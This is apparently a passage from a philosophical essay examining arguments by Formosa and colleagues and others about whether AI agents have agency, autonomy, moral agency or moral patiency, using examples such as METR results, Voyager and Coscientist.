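Acting well on one's own reasons also takes judgement about what is worth doing. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results concern competence and don't settle whether the models are autonomous, since people with poor judgement can still have their own values. But they count against treating long time horizons as evidence that agents can decide well for themselves.

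### The case against agency and autonomy

Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI systems have neither agency nor autonomy. Their case against basic agency comes down to four premises:

1. The systems pursue objectives that people specified in advance, so their goals are only apparent.
2. Behaviour that looks intentional, such as a robot's gesture, is merely a result of design.
3. Language models respond mechanically to prompts, and don't learn from experience as it happens or adapt to new contexts.
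4. They have no body that interacts continuously with its surroundings.

They add three premises against full autonomy:

5. The systems can't generate, change and rank their own goals.
6. They weigh options by criteria their designers supplied, and don't choose among meaningful options in the light of values they endorse.
7. They can't critically examine and revise their basic values.

They also think an autonomous agent needs attitudes such as self-respect. A language model can produce the sentence "I respect myself", but they say it can't develop the self-understanding that would make the sentence true.

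The third premise is the hardest to reconcile with newer systems. An agent that reads an error message, changes its approach and finishes hours of work is adapting to something its developers didn't foresee. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, also acquired new skills by combining ones it already had. This can count as learning even if only the agent's notes change and the network itself stays the same, though a defender of the premise could object. A man with severe memory loss who works from a notebook also learns from yesterday in a way that affects what he does today.

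The evidence against the fourth premise is weaker. Coscientist could run a real experiment through its laboratory equipment, so a language-model agent can interact with the physical world. But it had no body to keep alive, which is what matters most to enactive theorists. The fifth premise has weakened only for sub-goals, since agents now plan long tasks and contribute some research ideas.

Better performance barely affects the first premise, because an agent could do a year's work toward someone else's objective. The dispute here is about what agency requires. Ferreira (2026) accepts that a coding agent working for a developer has agency, and calls it delegated. Feng and colleagues (2025) count any impetus for action as an intention, which would include a user's request. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil likewise assume that every autonomous system starts with goals from its designer or, figuratively,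 from nature.

These defences seem right that goals set from outside don't rule out agency. Formosa and colleagues call the bacterium an agent because it adjusts its behaviour to survive, though it didn't choose that goal. If the difference between the bacterium and the machine is that the bacterium maintains itself, then their argument depends on self-maintenance, and it doesn't matter much that somebody specified the machine's objective in advance. The second premise has a similar weakness, since a designer could in principle build something that has intentions.

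The sixth and seventh premises are the strongest. The figures from METR and OpenAI do not show an agent endorsing its values or giving one up on reflection. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and took on values that others imposed. The comparison supports their claim that AI systems lack autonomy but weakens their claim that AI systems lack agency, because people raised under oppression still act.

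### Moral standing

Philosophers call someone a moral agent if others can hold them responsible for meeting moral requirements, and a moral patient if others can have duties towards them. A bear that steals food from campers isn't to blame, but torturing it for fun would be wrong, so the bear is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Formosa and colleagues suggest that an AI system might one day be a moral agent but not a moral patient.

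Their argument starts with two toasters, one that burns your hand and one with a light that warns you when it is hot. Both can affect people's welfare, but neither is a moral agent. An imaginary third toaster turns on its light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people, but it can do so little that it hardly counts as a moral agent. A system that could weigh moral principles in a wide range of unfamiliar situations might have a limited form of moral agency, perhaps without being conscious. They think the most promising design would combine learning from examples with ethical rules that filter the learning.

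Formosa and colleagues argue that moral patiency does require consciousness, because a patient must be able to register that something has helped or frustrated its interests. It need not feel pleasure or pain. They imagine a "Vulcan" who has no such feelings but is consciously aware that his plans have failed. On this view, people could have no duties towards a system without consciousness, even if it had duties towards them. Floridi and Sanders thought the idea of a moral agent that isn't a patient "utterly unrealistic". Formosa and colleagues admit that their link between consciousness and patiency needs more defence than they give it.

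Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are more inclined to connect autonomy with moral treatment. They write that if a system's actions were authentic as ours are, treating it as an instrument might no longer be appropriate. They ask whether developers should instead build only machines that run by themselves, which people could keep using as tools. But their model of agency deliberately leaves out consciousness, so a system could fit it without being a moral patient by Formosa and colleagues' standard.

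Some philosophers would, as a precaution, extend moral consideration to machines that behave like moral patients. Formosa and colleagues accept that there may be practical reasons to treat a machine *as if* it were a moral patient, but deny that this would make it one. On their view, a user who deletes a software agent's notes after a year of work may destroy something useful, but can wrong the agent only if it is conscious.
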